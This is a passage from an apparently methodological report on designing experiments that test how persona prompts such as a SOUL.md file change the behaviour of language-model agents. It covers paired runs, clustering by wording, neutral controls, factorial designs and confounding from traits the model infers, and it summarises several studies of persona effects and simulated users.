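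The Eko graph of activities doesn't need this correction. Cloos and colleagues counted each agent's distinct activities and then averaged over the cohort, and an agent's count doesn't depend on the size of its cohort. The bias could enter only if a reader used the two activity charts to compare which activities occur anywhere in each cohort. It would make the five agents look less varied than the thirteen, so it cannot explain why Cloos and colleagues saw no clear difference.

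### Pairing runs

Instead of only making the arms similar on average, a researcher can match individual runs, one with the persona and one without, and analyse the difference within each pair. If the outcomes of paired runs have a correlation of r, the variance of that difference is

2s²(1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the experiment needs half as many runs, and with r = 0 pairing gains nothing.

Pairing by task often works well because some tasks are hard for every agent. When both arms attempt the same twenty tasks, the difficulty of each task cancels out of the comparison. Pairing by starting world works the same way. All the Eko agents lived on the same island with the same objects, so their starting worlds already matched. Putting one agent from each arm on each of nine different islands would cancel out differences between islands and also show whether an effect holds in more than one world.

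A shared random seed correlates two runs much more weakly once their prompts differ. In the earlier example with token probabilities of 73% and 88%, a shared draw gives both runs the same token 85% of the time, against 67% for separate draws. But after twenty such tokens, only 4% of pairs would still match (the writer's own calculation). Over thirty hours, r is likely to be close to zero.

Pairing runs that have little in common can make an effect harder to detect in a small experiment. If the persona had no effect, each within-pair difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so the paired permutation test flips the signs of these differences. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. An unpaired permutation test with five runs per cohort can reach 0.008. A researcher who uses the paired test at the 5%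 level therefore needs at least six pairs and a good reason to expect that paired runs resemble each other.

### Personas that react to the same wording

Paired tests also assume that the pairs are independent, which can fail when many simulated people read the same text. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) examines generative surveys, in which a model answers market research questions as many different customers. Each persona rates both messages being compared, so researchers usually treat each persona as one pair.

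Helm and Priebe wrote system prompts that gave each of 100 shoppers an age, gender, occupation, income and marital status. Each shopper read that a customer wanted to buy sneakers or boots and answered whether the product would interest them too. Since models are sensitive to wording, the sneaker message came in 50 paraphrases and the boot message in 25. Ten models from the Mistral and Qwen families answered every combination of shopper and message 20 times, for 1.5 million replies.

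To measure false positives, Helm and Priebe split the sneaker paraphrases into two halves and tested whether the shopper personas preferred one half to the other. Both halves describe the same product, so a test at the 5% level should find a preference in about 5% of samples. The sign test counts how many personas lean each way and compares the result with coin tosses. With 50 personas and ten paraphrases, it found a preference in 31% to 71% of samples for nine of the ten models. The tenth model answered "yes" to everything. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for the size of each preference, produced too many false positives as well.

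This happens because a phrase that appeals to one persona tends to appeal to the others. If such shared reactions account for 10% of the variance in the personas' preferences, the design effect from the earlier discussion of clustering is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 for ten personas and 5.9 for fifty. A test that ignores it would have a false-positive rate of about 16% with ten personas and 42% with fifty (the writer's own calculation). Adding personas raises this rate because it shrinks the error that the test accounts for but not the shared reaction.

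Helm and Priebe therefore treat the paraphrase as the unit of analysis. For each paraphrase, they average the difference between the two messages over all personas. They then flip the signs of these averages at random many times and calculate how often the overall difference is at least as large as the observed one. In the comparison of sneakers with sneakers, with 50 personas and ten paraphrases, this test found a preference in 2% to 8% of samples.

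For a fixed number of replies, using more paraphrases can detect a difference more reliably than collecting more replies to each paraphrase. With 50 personas and 100 replies from each persona per message, 20 paraphrases with 5 replies each detected the difference between sneakers and boots in every sample for Ministral 14B, one of the Mistral models. Five paraphrases with 20 replies each detected it in only 49%. Part of this gap comes from the test. With five paraphrases, as with five pairs of runs, an exact test that checks every combination could never give a p-value below 0.0625. As Helm and Priebe describe the procedure, their test draws combinations at random, so a p-value below 0.05 with five paraphrases would be due to chance in which combinations were drawn. Their results for ten or twenty paraphrases do not have this problem.

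The experiment covers one pair of products and yes-or-no answers, and the result also depended on the model. Ministral 8B leaned towards sneakers, while the Qwen model of the same size leaned towards boots. An equivalent agent experiment would use several wordings of the persona file, each in its own runs, and count each wording as one observation of what that kind of persona does.

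## Whether the effect belongs to the prompt that was changed

When two comparable cohorts differ by more than chance, something in the changed text had an effect. A researcher who credits the persona with that effect relies on three premises:

1. The arms differed only in the prompt.
2. The prompts differed only in the persona.
3. The wording of the prompt stands for the persona in general.

If the researcher kept the model, software and schedule the same in both arms, the arms differed only in the prompt. Differences that develop during the runs do not contradict this. For instance, after the first hour, each Eko agent's prompt also contains the agent's own notes. If the original instructions made the notes differ between the arms, that difference is part of the effect. Comparing only agents with similar notes would remove some of the effect from the result.

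The other two premises fail more often, and neither a larger cohort nor a better schedule can repair them.

### Why deleting SOUL.md forced a second change

The full system prompt in the island study contains the line "Embody SOUL.md's persona and tone." If Cloos and colleagues had deleted only SOUL.md, this line would have referred to a missing file, and an agent might have searched for it, written its own, or recorded in its notes that something was broken. So the researchers also had to change the system prompt.

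They replaced the whole prompt, although deleting that one line would have been enough. The replacement also removed instructions that have little to do with character, such as reading the workspace files at the start of each session, keeping terminal commands under 30 seconds and avoiding endless exchanges with the automatic message. Some of these could affect the result directly. The chart of activities comes from the agents' memory files, so an agent with fewer reminders to update its memory might record fewer activities even if it did the same things.

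A bundled change alters several things at once, so its effect can't be attributed to any one of them. Bundling also weakens a finding of no difference, because two effects can cancel. For example, SOUL.md might add three activities to an agent's repertoire while the housekeeping instructions in the long prompt remove three. The arms would then look the same even though both texts changed the agent's behavior.

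Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, though. If the file and the long prompt both push agents towards more activity, or if one of them does nothing, removing both is a stronger test than removing the file alone. The ablation is then good evidence against a very large effect of SOUL.md, the only size of effect that thirteen runs against five can reliably detect. It also suits the broader question of whether the agents' play depends on these instructions at all.

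### Putting a neutral file in its place

A cleaner control keeps the full system prompt and changes only the contents of SOUL.md. That way, the line about embodying the file still refers to something, and both arms have a file with the same name in the same position.

To write such a file, a researcher would keep the headings, the passage about memory and the closing note that the file is read-only, since these parts of SOUL.md don't describe a character. They would replace each remaining sentence with a neutral one of about the same length and form, then count the tokens in both versions. Finally, they would ask a few people who don't know the hypothesis to read the new file and say what kind of character it suggests.

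That last check is necessary because "neutral" can mean several things. A page about rock formation has no character in it, but the system prompt still instructs the agent to embody the file's persona. A page about a calm and orderly being gives the agent something to embody, but it is another persona. Each control answers a different question:

| What the control arm has instead of SOUL.md | What the difference between the arms measures |
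|---|---|
| No file, and a reduced system prompt | The file together with most of the system prompt |
| An unrelated text of equal length | This character description against any text in that place |
| A calm, incurious character, described at equal length | This character against another one |
| SOUL.md with neutral sentences in place of those on curiosity, boredom and exploration | Those sentences alone |

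Even a text that seems irrelevant can change what a model does. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 sets of questions on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Adding only a name, such as Gustavo, or a favourite colour to the prompt lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. The measure takes the worst result from a group of such personas, so a typical name or colour must do less harm. A researcher can guard against an unlucky choice of neutral file by writing two or three. If agents with these files behave alike and agents with SOUL.md behave differently, the content of SOUL.md is a more credible cause.

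### A reversal without a matching control

*Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (Nakajima, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on a missing control text. GPT-4.1 played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher by defecting, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Sixteen versions of the model each had one sentence describing a person, and a "bare" version had none.

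In one test, Nakajima swapped the names of the two options, so that "Cooperate" now had the higher payoff. Without a persona sentence, the model still chose "Defect" in all 40 decisions, despite its lower payoff. Adding any of the tested persona sentences reversed this choice.

All sixteen personas reversed the choice, although they included agreeable and competitive characters, and patient and impulsive ones, so their particular traits are an unlikely explanation. Having a personality may make the model pay attention to its interests, but Nakajima acknowledges that any added sentence might have reversed the choice by disrupting the usual format. Nakajima did not test this with a meaningless prefix of the same length, punctuation and position, and that control matters more because the traits are unlikely to explain the result.

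The test has a second ambiguity. For the models with a persona, the option that paid more also had the friendlier name, so they may have chosen it for the money or for the name.

### Which part of the persona matters

Comparison with a neutral file would show that the content of SOUL.md has an effect, but not which part of the content causes it. An agent might change activities often because it is curious or because it gets bored. The statement that it is not a chatbot might make the model less inclined to stop and wait for a user, which would increase activity without any curiosity. The model may also infer traits that the file never mentions.

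Sorting existing prompts by their features is a poor way to separate such explanations. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 prompts that ask language models to grade texts, and coded them for features such as length, role and how strictly they fixed the output format. Models agreed more in their grades when the format was stricter (p = 0.0007). But stricter prompts also tended to differ in other ways, and controlling for the other features cut the relationship by more than half, to a level that chance could explain (p = 0.17). The relationship nearly vanished in a set of prompts written specifically to vary strictness.

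It is better to change one part deliberately. For SOUL.md, a researcher could divide the text into six components:

- the claim to be someone and not a chatbot
- the agent's birth in its world
- curiosity, boredom and exploration
- the wish to observe before acting
- opinions, humour and swearing
- the instructions about memory

They would then run the complete file and six versions, each with one component replaced by neutral sentences. At 16 runs per version, enough to detect an effect of one standard deviation, this takes 112 runs and costs about $20,000 (the writer's own calculation).

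Removing parts of a prompt one at a time can miss the effect of parts that duplicate each other. If the sentence about boredom is removed but the one about curiosity remains, the agent may behave as before. Someone who tested each sentence this way might conclude that neither matters, although removing both would change a great deal. The list therefore has curiosity, boredom and exploration as a single component. If removing it has an effect, a smaller experiment can test its parts separately.

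The memory experiment on the island came closer to removing only the thing being tested. Deleting agent 2's note about extra cubes harmed only its tower building. The other three goals served as negative controls, which are outcomes the manipulation should leave unchanged. If they had changed too, something other than the missing technique would have affected the agent, such as damage to the rest of its notes.

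Even a narrow deletion can have side effects. Without its note on throwing objects in mid-jump, agent 1 got more objects onto the Spire when that was the goal. Cloos and colleagues suggest that it carried the objects up instead, which is slower but more reliable.

Negative controls are harder to find for a persona, because a persona could influence almost anything an agent does. One candidate is the speed at which the provider's server generates tokens. A character description has no obvious way to change that speed, so a difference between the arms would suggest that they ran on different servers or at different times of day.

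### Crossing two changes

Running two models in two programs, as proposed earlier, would be a 2 × 2 factorial design, one that tests every combination of two changes. The same approach can separate SOUL.md from the system prompt. The researcher would combine SOUL.md or a neutral file with the full or the reduced system prompt. Here are invented averages for the number of activities per agent:

| | Reduced system prompt | Full system prompt |
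|---|---|---|
| Neutral file | 8 | 9 |
| SOUL.md | 9 | 14 |

SOUL.md adds one activity with the reduced prompt (9 − 8) and five with the full prompt (14 − 9). Its main effect is the average of these two increases, which is three activities. The interaction is the difference between them, which is four activities, and it measures how much the file's effect depends on the system prompt. This interaction would be plausible, since only the full prompt instructs the agent to embody the file.

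A two-arm experiment, like the ablation, would compare 14 activities with 8 and find a difference of six. It could not show that one of the six comes from the file alone, one from the prompt alone, and four from the combination. Removing one thing at a time from the full setup would also mislead. Removing the file lowers the count by five, and so does shortening the prompt, which suggests a total of ten, but doing both lowers it by only six.

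The same design would reveal effects that cancel each other out. If the averages were 10 and 7 in the top row and 13 and 10 in the bottom row, the two arms of the ablation would tie at 10, even though SOUL.md adds three activities with either prompt.

Detecting an interaction takes more runs than detecting a main effect. The main effect of the file uses every run, since it compares the half that have the file with the half that don't. With n runs in each of the four cells, the main effect has a standard error of s/√n and the interaction has one of 2s/√n. If the standard deviation is three activities, detecting the main effect of three with 80% power takes 8 runs per cell, or 32 in total, for about $5,800. Detecting the interaction of four takes 18 per cell, or 72, for about $13,000 (the writer's own calculation).

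Factorial designs can also reduce the number of runs needed for the search through SOUL.md. Six components that are each present or absent make 64 combinations, but statisticians have worked out sets of 16 in which every component is present half the time. Running each of the 16 twice would take 32 runs, enough to detect a main effect of one standard deviation for any of the six components. Removing one component at a time would take 112 runs. Such a set keeps the main effects separate from interactions between two components, but it cannot separate all of those interactions from one another.

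*Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026) studied how GPT-5 interprets academic citations. It crossed two versions of the basic prompt with paragraphs that nudged the model towards certain interpretations, then counted how often the model reused words from those paragraphs. A four-step version of the prompt made the model reuse general citation terms less often, but raised its use of words beginning with "genealog" by 3.6 percentage points. A study with only one basic prompt could not have shown that the prompt's structure also changed the model's vocabulary.

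### One wording as a sample of one

Generalizing from one wording to the persona assumes that other wordings, which nobody ran, would give similar results. A hundred people asked to describe a curious, easily bored agent would write a hundred different files, and SOUL.md is one of them.

Psychologists have argued about a similar problem since 1973, when Herbert Clark criticised how researchers analysed experiments on language. To find out whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs, an experimenter might show fifty people twenty nouns and twenty verbs. The usual tests treated the people as a sample from a larger population but the words as fixed, as though no other nouns and verbs existed. A significant result might then hold only for those forty words, and testing more people would not help. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson used simulations to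 measure the error. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for differences only between people, or only between words, produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

The same thing happens with personas. Let the average number of activities without a persona be known exactly, and let runs with the same wording have a standard deviation of three activities. Different wordings of the same persona also differ in their true averages, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If a researcher tests V wordings with R runs each, the variance of the estimated persona effect is

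1.5²/V + 3²/(V × R)

This is the earlier formula for testing more agents or testing each agent more often, with wordings in place of agents. The table shows the standard error for different designs, calculated for this report from invented numbers.

| Wordings | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error (activities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.73 |
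| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.34 |

Ninety more runs of the same wording barely improve the estimate, and no number of runs could bring the standard error below 1.5. A researcher who ignores variation between wordings would calculate a standard error of 3/√100, or 0.30, and report an interval about five times too narrow. More runs narrow this interval around the average for that one wording, so a 95% interval would contain the persona's true average effect about 70% of the time with 10 runs, 30% with 100 and 10% with 1,000.

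*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same pattern in a simulation of models that grade texts. Intervals calculated without accounting for the choice of prompt, model and temperature contained the true value 42% of the time with few texts and 7% with many.

Even a study of a hundred wordings needs several runs of each to show how much the wording matters. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that studies with one reply per prompt can mistake random variation for an effect of the prompt.

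### How much wording matters in practice

The invented 1.5 could be far too high or too low for a real persona. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested rewordings meant to preserve the meaning of a classification prompt. Replacing words with synonyms changed the results by about 3 percentage points, which chance could explain. Restructuring the clauses gave results that differed from those of the other wordings by 8 to 28 points.

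In one project, Nakajima found both a large effect of prompt wording and no detectable effect. With no persona in the prompt, GPT-4.1 cooperated in none of 40 opening decisions of a repeated game. After Nakajima reworded and moved the sentence stating the chance that the game would continue, the model cooperated in 37 of 40. That sentence was the most influential of six parts of the prompt, so its effect isn't typical, but the 40 decisions came from new games run after Nakajima had selected it. In 640 one-round games, a change of wording shifted cooperation by 0.6 points, with a standard error of 2.1.

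Messing also found a case in which wording mattered little. When three models classified replies as safe or unsafe, wording accounted for 4% of the variance, while disagreement between the models about particular replies accounted for 44%. However, a language model wrote the rephrasings, and Messing expects those written by different researchers to vary more.

Nobody can yet predict which wordings will matter. None of the features examined in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* consistently raised agreement between models. Researchers therefore have to measure the variation with their own model and task, for example by piloting a few independently written versions of the persona.

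Nakajima's persona panel used sixteen persona sentences, with six games per sentence in each condition, or 96 games per condition. By one estimate, 86% to 96% of the variation lay between the sentences, so the 96 games carried about as much information as 16.5 to 18.2 independent ones. Another of Nakajima's estimates puts the share nearer to half, which would make the games worth about 26 to 29 independent ones (the writer's calculation). Some of this variation was intended, since the sentences described different traits. But each sentence also had its own name and occupation, so Nakajima does not attribute the differences to the traits alone.

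Nakajima also analyzed 352 games in which the persona conflicted with the text of the task. The model followed the task in 12.8% of them. Treating the games as independent gives a 95% interval of 9.2% to 17.2%. When Nakajima clustered games that had the same persona and type of conflict, the interval widened by almost half, to 7.1% to 18.9%.

Treating wordings as a sample has limits. Researchers can't draw at random from all possible descriptions of a curious agent, and a set written by one person covers only that person's style. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, say that Clark's critique has been profoundly influential but that researchers often misunderstand how to apply it. Carefully matching the words in the two conditions, for instance, removes much of the problem.

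Persona studies can use matching too. Several people would each write two persona files, one curious and one neutral, with the same layout and sentence structure. Effects of the layout cancel within each pair, and the average difference over pairs estimates the effect of the persona. Each pair counts as one observation of that effect.

Researchers should also choose the prompt wordings beforehand and report all of them. *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models* repeated a published simulation of survey respondents using 66 defensible combinations of settings, such as the model and the prompt format. The correlation between simulated and human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher who chose the settings after seeing the results could have reported either a failure or a success.

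### Whether a measured effect carries over

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, avoided bundled personas by comparing prompts that differed in exactly one attribute, such as high or low tolerance for risk. The models had to choose between answers A and B. Because the models were open, with seven to nine billion parameters, the researchers could read the probabilities directly and did not have to sample replies. They defined

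z = log p(A) − log p(B)

and measured the effect of an attribute as the change in z when its value changed. If the probability of A rises from 50% to 73%, the effect is about 1.

They measured 57 attributes in pairs of models, one before and one after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For each attribute and type of question, they calculated a multiplier for how training changed the effect. They then tested whether multipliers learned with one prompt could predict effects on new questions with a different prompt.

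After a change of wording, relearned multipliers predicted better than the old ones in all six pairs tested, even when the researchers rescaled the old ones by a common factor. In three pairs, the rescaled old multipliers did worse than a single multiplier for all attributes. The old pattern held up better when only the examples in the prompt changed, remaining useful in four of six pairs.

The old and new multipliers had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, mostly because of their shared average. Without it, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. A similar overall pattern is therefore weak evidence that the effects of individual attributes carry over.

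Patterns also transferred poorly between models. With one common factor, multipliers borrowed from another model predicted worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases, and significantly worse in 29 of those. The practical loss may be small, because even in the clearest case separate multipliers reduced the typical prediction error only from 1.054 to 1.010 on the z scale. The tests also used small models choosing between two answers, a very different task from spending thirty hours on an island.

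Prompting guides often recommend telling a model that it is a world-class expert. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Wharton School, tested this advice on six models from 2024 and 2025. The test used 198 doctoral-level science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry, each asked 25 times per prompt.

No expert persona reliably improved accuracy on the science questions. On the other set of questions, expert personas helped only Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose accuracy rose by 8.9 percentage points with the engineering expert. The later Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain. Personas with little knowledge, such as a toddler who believes the moon is made of cheese, often lowered accuracy.

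Oddly, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the science questions 9.8 points better with the young child persona (p = 0.005). Eleven personas and six models allow up to 66 comparisons. If the tests were independent and no persona had any effect, there would be a 28% chance of at least one p-value that low (this report's calculation). Basil and colleagues treat the result as a quirk of the model.

In their experiment, when Gemini 2.5 Flash had the persona of an expert in an unrelated field, it refused to answer in more than 10 of 25 attempts on average, usually saying it lacked the expertise. Refusals can lower the score, so a lower score in that condition does not mean that the persona made the model reason worse.

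For the science questions, the baseline also included some persona, because the standard system prompt already described the model as a very intelligent assistant. The comparison therefore shows the effect of adding an expert persona to that description. The effect might be larger with an empty prompt.

Thousands of replies per prompt make the results for these prompts precise. But the expert prompts all used one sentence template with different subjects filled in, so they are weaker evidence that expert personas in general do not help than the number of replies might suggest. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested other models and wordings and found that expert personas had a positive or no significant effect on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. With one type of expert, Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks. Both studies are compatible with an effect that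 is often close to zero and varies with the model, the task and the wording of the prompt.

### When one exact prompt is all that matters

A developer about to release an agent with SOUL.md can object that none of this concerns them. They will deploy this exact file, so they need to know how agents with it behave, not what curious personas do in general. Messing accepts the same argument for the choice of model, since a team that will deploy one particular model needs to know about that model, not the average of several.

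For this purpose, the developer is right, and wording variance does not enter the standard error. Bundling is also harmless, because if the choice is between the full prompt with SOUL.md and the short prompt without it, comparing the two answers the question directly. Adding a neutral file that nobody intends to deploy would tell us little more.

The developer still needs comparable cohorts and enough runs, and the test has to use the same model, software and kind of task as the released agent. If the developer later changes the prompt, even by cutting the passage about swearing or moving a paragraph, or switches to a newer model, the original hundred runs no longer show how the agent will behave, and the new version needs its own runs.

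## What a model infers from a persona beyond what it says

Changing one part of a persona may change several traits of the character the model plays. Suppose a researcher replaces only the sentences in SOUL.md about curiosity, boredom and exploration with neutral ones, and finds that agents with the original sentences take up more activities. A character that is curious, easily bored and new to its world resembles a child, and a model playing a child may also take more risks and write more playfully. The neutral sentences may suggest someone older and calmer, so curiosity may have little to do with the difference in activities.

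### The effect of a text and the effect of a trait

Let t₁ be the persona text, t₀ the control text, and x everything about the character that neither text specifies, such as its age. P(x | t) is how often the model plays a character with background x after reading text t. The average outcome in an arm is

average(t) = Σ_x E[Y | t, x] × P(x | t)

The effect of the text is average(t₁) − average(t₀). If the researcher assigns the texts at random, the experiment estimates this effect without bias even when the backgrounds differ, because the text caused that difference. The effect of the trait compares the same mix of backgrounds in both arms:

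trait effect = Σ_x (E[Y | t₁, x] − E[Y | t₀, x]) × P(x)

Here P(x) doesn't depend on the text. In an experiment on people this holds automatically, because a person's age doesn't depend on the arm they join.

The following invented averages show how far apart the two effects can be.

| Activities per run | Model plays a child | Model plays an adult |
|---|---|---|
| With the curiosity sentences | 14 | 8 |
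| With neutral sentences | 12 | 6 |

Curiosity adds two activities at either age. If the model plays a child in 80% of runs with the curiosity sentences and in 20% of runs without them, the arms average 12.8 and 7.2 activities. The total effect of the text is 5.6 activities, of which 3.6 come from the change in age. If the percentages are reversed, the arms average 9.2 and 10.8, and the curiosity sentences appear to reduce activity by 1.6. More runs would only make the estimate of 5.6 or −1.6 more precise.

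Lin's review of psychological research with language models calls this problem "background-reconstruction confounding". It also describes a more basic problem, in which the text changes the probabilities of certain words without producing anything like the trait. For example, telling a model that everyone agrees with a claim makes words of agreement more likely, but conformity in people involves status and a need to belong. In such cases the effect of the trait is not clearly defined for the model, and the researcher can report only the effect of the text.

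### A simulated shopper who draws conclusions from the price

The best-known demonstration of the problem, first posted in 2023, uses prices instead of personas. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) varied the price of each of 40 grocery products in eleven steps, from zero to twice the usual price. GPT-4o-mini played the customer and gave 50 replies for each product and price.

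In some prompts, the researchers left a blank for a detail that the experiment was supposed to hold constant: the price the customer paid last time, the price of a competing brand, or the number of days until the product expires. The model filled in higher numbers for all three when the researchers set a higher price for the product. These details are correlated with price in real shops, since a shop that charges more for one brand often charges more for others. The model learned from text about such shops, so it filled in the blanks as if the price had been observed in one.

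The simulated purchases were implausible too. Among about 1,000 people who answered the same kind of question, fewer were willing to buy as the price rose. Simulated customers became more likely to buy as the price rose, then less likely, even when prices of zero were excluded. One possible reason is that a low price suggests old stock, but Gui and Toubia did not test which assumption was responsible.

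Gui and Toubia filled in some of the missing details by giving the model 500 customer descriptions per product, with age, income and other demographics. This improved the demand curve but did not fully correct it. For Coca-Cola, they also stated that a competing brand cost $8.26. The simulated customers then bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than that and refused it otherwise. Stating the competitor's price stopped the model from guessing it but also made it the deciding factor, although real shoppers often don't check it.

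In another test, they added details in twelve steps to descriptions of real survey participants and compared the simulated purchase rates with the real ones. The average error was 0.225 with fourteen demographic details and fell to 0.097 when they added a score for how readily each person spends money. As they added more details, the error mostly rose, reaching 0.193 with all thirty. They report only one order of adding the details, so the result doesn't show whether the number of details or the particular later ones raised the error.

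Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguity. A prompt that mentions a price of $5 can stand for two questions: what customers would do if someone set the price at $5, and what customers do where the price happens to be $5. The correct answers differ, so even a perfect model would get one wrong, because it receives the same prompt for both. Persona prompts have the same ambiguity. A researcher who writes "You are curious" could be asking how this character would behave if it were more curious, or how curious characters usually behave.

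Their solution is to explain in the prompt that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer doesn't know this. This reduced the error for every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still large, since always guessing 50% could never be off by more than 0.5. After further training on the human answers, the error was 0.113 with the experiment described, compared with 0.134 when neither the training nor the test prompts described it.

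However, the revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts what customers do, which may account for part of the improvement.

### Why disclosure can defeat the purpose

Researchers usually don't tell participants the hypothesis, because people who know it may act as they think the researcher wants. Gui and Toubia acknowledge this benefit of blinding but argue that in simulations it may no longer justify the confounding that blinding causes. Their argument is reasonable when the goal is to predict people, because the customers described in the prompt still don't know the hypothesis.

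On the island, the researcher measures the agent's own behaviour. A prompt explaining that researchers assign curiosity at random would turn the agent into a participant who knows the hypothesis, or into a forecaster who acts out what curious agents are supposed to do. Giving both arms the explanation would make the comparison fair, but the researcher wanted to study uninformed agents. Lin raises a similar concern that prompts specifying a task too closely may measure only how well the model follows instructions.

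### Simulated users whose race changes

Another approach is to leave the model uninformed and check whether its assumptions differ between the arms. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied simulated users who start with the same persona and then have different experiences. A model simulating a 30-year-old man might portray him as a serious athlete if a health coach discusses exercise in technical terms, but as less active if the coach speaks more generally. Lin and colleagues call this change user drift. If the less active man is more satisfied, his coach may have been better, or he may be easier to please.

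To detect drift in the unstated parts of a character, they asked the simulated users about attributes that the treatment could not change in a real person, such as race. These questions are negative controls. A good one has an answer that the treatment would not affect in a real experiment, but that depends on the unstated parts of the character that might drift. They put each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that one answer could not influence another.

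In the survey experiment, each persona consisted of the age and sex of a real respondent. The model read a statement for or against treating border security as a priority, then rated the importance of reducing illegal immigration. The negative controls were race, citizenship, political party, ideology and five other policy questions. In a second experiment, a recommendation agent either praised or criticised a book or film, and the simulated user said how likely they were to read or watch it. One control in this experiment was whether the user had heard of the title before. Most models simulated 100 personas with 30 repetitions in each arm, while Gemini 3 Flash simulated ten with five repetitions.

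For each persona, Lin and colleagues measured the shift with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two arms' shares of each answer. If 50% of replies in one arm name the Republican party, 30% the Democratic party and 20% neither, and the shares in the other arm are 30%, 50% and 20%, the distance is 0.2. This means that one reply in five in one arm would have to change for the arms to match.

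They plot these distances and describe the initial shifts as substantial across models and datasets. In the survey, most models shifted by similar amounts, but the small Gemma-3-4B shifted much more. With films, Gemma-3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B hardly shifted. Lin and colleagues suggest that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring a coherent character, but the survey result for Gemma-3-4B does not fit that explanation.

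As they point out, chance alone also produces a positive distance. Even if nothing has changed, the distance with 30 replies per arm averages about 0.10 when two answers are equally common and about 0.21 when five are. With two equally common answers and only five replies per arm, as for Gemini, it averages about 0.25 (the writer's own calculation). A researcher who uses this measure should therefore compare it with the distances produced by reshuffling the arm labels.

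The negative controls also differ in quality. A statement about border security could change a real person's view of terrorism, so a shift on that policy question is weak evidence of a changed character. Race and citizenship are safer controls but less sensitive, because a simulated user may change in other ways while those stay the same. For some models in the book experiment, the demographic answers barely moved, but the estimated effect of the recommendation kept changing as the researchers added details to the persona.

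To reduce the drift, Lin and colleagues asked the simulated users in both arms for further details, picked one of the answers at random, and added it to the persona in both arms. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status increased the distance for several models. Adding religion and a set of questions closely related to immigration then lowered it. The estimated effect of the leading statement changed during the first rounds and then levelled off, which suggests that drift had distorted the original estimate. The method worked less consistently for books and films, and it had little effect on GPT-OSS-20B.

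### Risk preference and the colour of a phone case

In a persona experiment the persona is the treatment, so the equivalent check is whether changing one trait also changes unrelated choices. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model chooses between two phone cases for a user who prefers either variable or stable sales figures. The cases have the same price, fit and grip, but one is vivid tangerine and the other muted pewter. Changing only this risk preference can change which colour the model chooses. All thirteen models in the study showed shifts of this kind in unrelated choices.

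Such a shift breaks no instruction if the prompt says nothing about colour. Ren and colleagues therefore compared three versions of each prompt. The first didn't mention the unrelated attribute, the second gave the user a definite preference, such as muted finishes, and the third said the user had no consistent leaning. The test requires only that the choice probabilities stay the same when the risk preference changes, so a user without a preference doesn't have to pick each colour half the time.

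The controlled comparison used five open models and 477 test cases. Each case combined a question with a rule under which the target trait should have no effect on the unrelated choice. A case counted as shifted if the total variation distance exceeded 0.15. The probabilities were read directly from the models, so sampling noise did not inflate the distances.

When the prompt gave a definite preference, between 0% and 3.6% of cases shifted, depending on the model, compared with 37.7% to 76.3% when it explicitly stated no preference. In a separate set of 160 questions, 51% to 81% shifted under stated neutrality, but at most one of 320 comparisons per model did when the prompt gave a definite preference. The persona's intended effect on risky decisions remained almost unchanged under stated neutrality, so the models had not simply ignored the persona.

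An association between risk and vivid colours explains only part of this. Changing how patient the user was also shifted most choices between horizontal and vertical layouts. But when the options were equally saturated reds and blues, two models' choices hardly shifted under stated neutrality, while two others' shifted on more than four fifths of the questions. A researcher can't assume that a trait and an apparently unrelated choice are independent in a particular model.

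These shifts can also distort the effect under study. Ren and colleagues told five models that brochure colours were random, then had them choose between a volatile and a stable investment fund for users with no colour preference. When the volatile fund had the vivid label, changing the user from risk-averse to risk-seeking raised the probability of choosing it by 95.0 percentage points on average. With the labels swapped, the increase was 69.5 points. The gap between the two labellings was large in three models, while the other two showed almost none or a slight one in the opposite direction. Asking the models about the user would not have revealed the problem, because they usually reported correctly that the user had no colour preference.

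The researchers also looked for the cause inside the models. When a model processes a token, attention determines how much it draws on each earlier token. Blocking attention from the question and answer options to the trait description reduced the average shift under stated neutrality from 0.328 to 0.065. It also removed 97% of the persona's intended effect, because the model uses the same connection for the intended effect and the shift. A definite colour preference leaves this connection intact but favours one option so strongly that the risk preference can barely change the choice.

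A definite preference can therefore hide an unwanted influence without removing it, and it can also have side effects. In Qwen3-32B, giving the user a definite preference reduced the intended effect of the risk preference to 82% of its original size in the worst case. The experiments used short choices between two options, and the neutrality results come from models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how large such shifts would be in a thirty-hour run with a larger model.

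### Recognising the experiment

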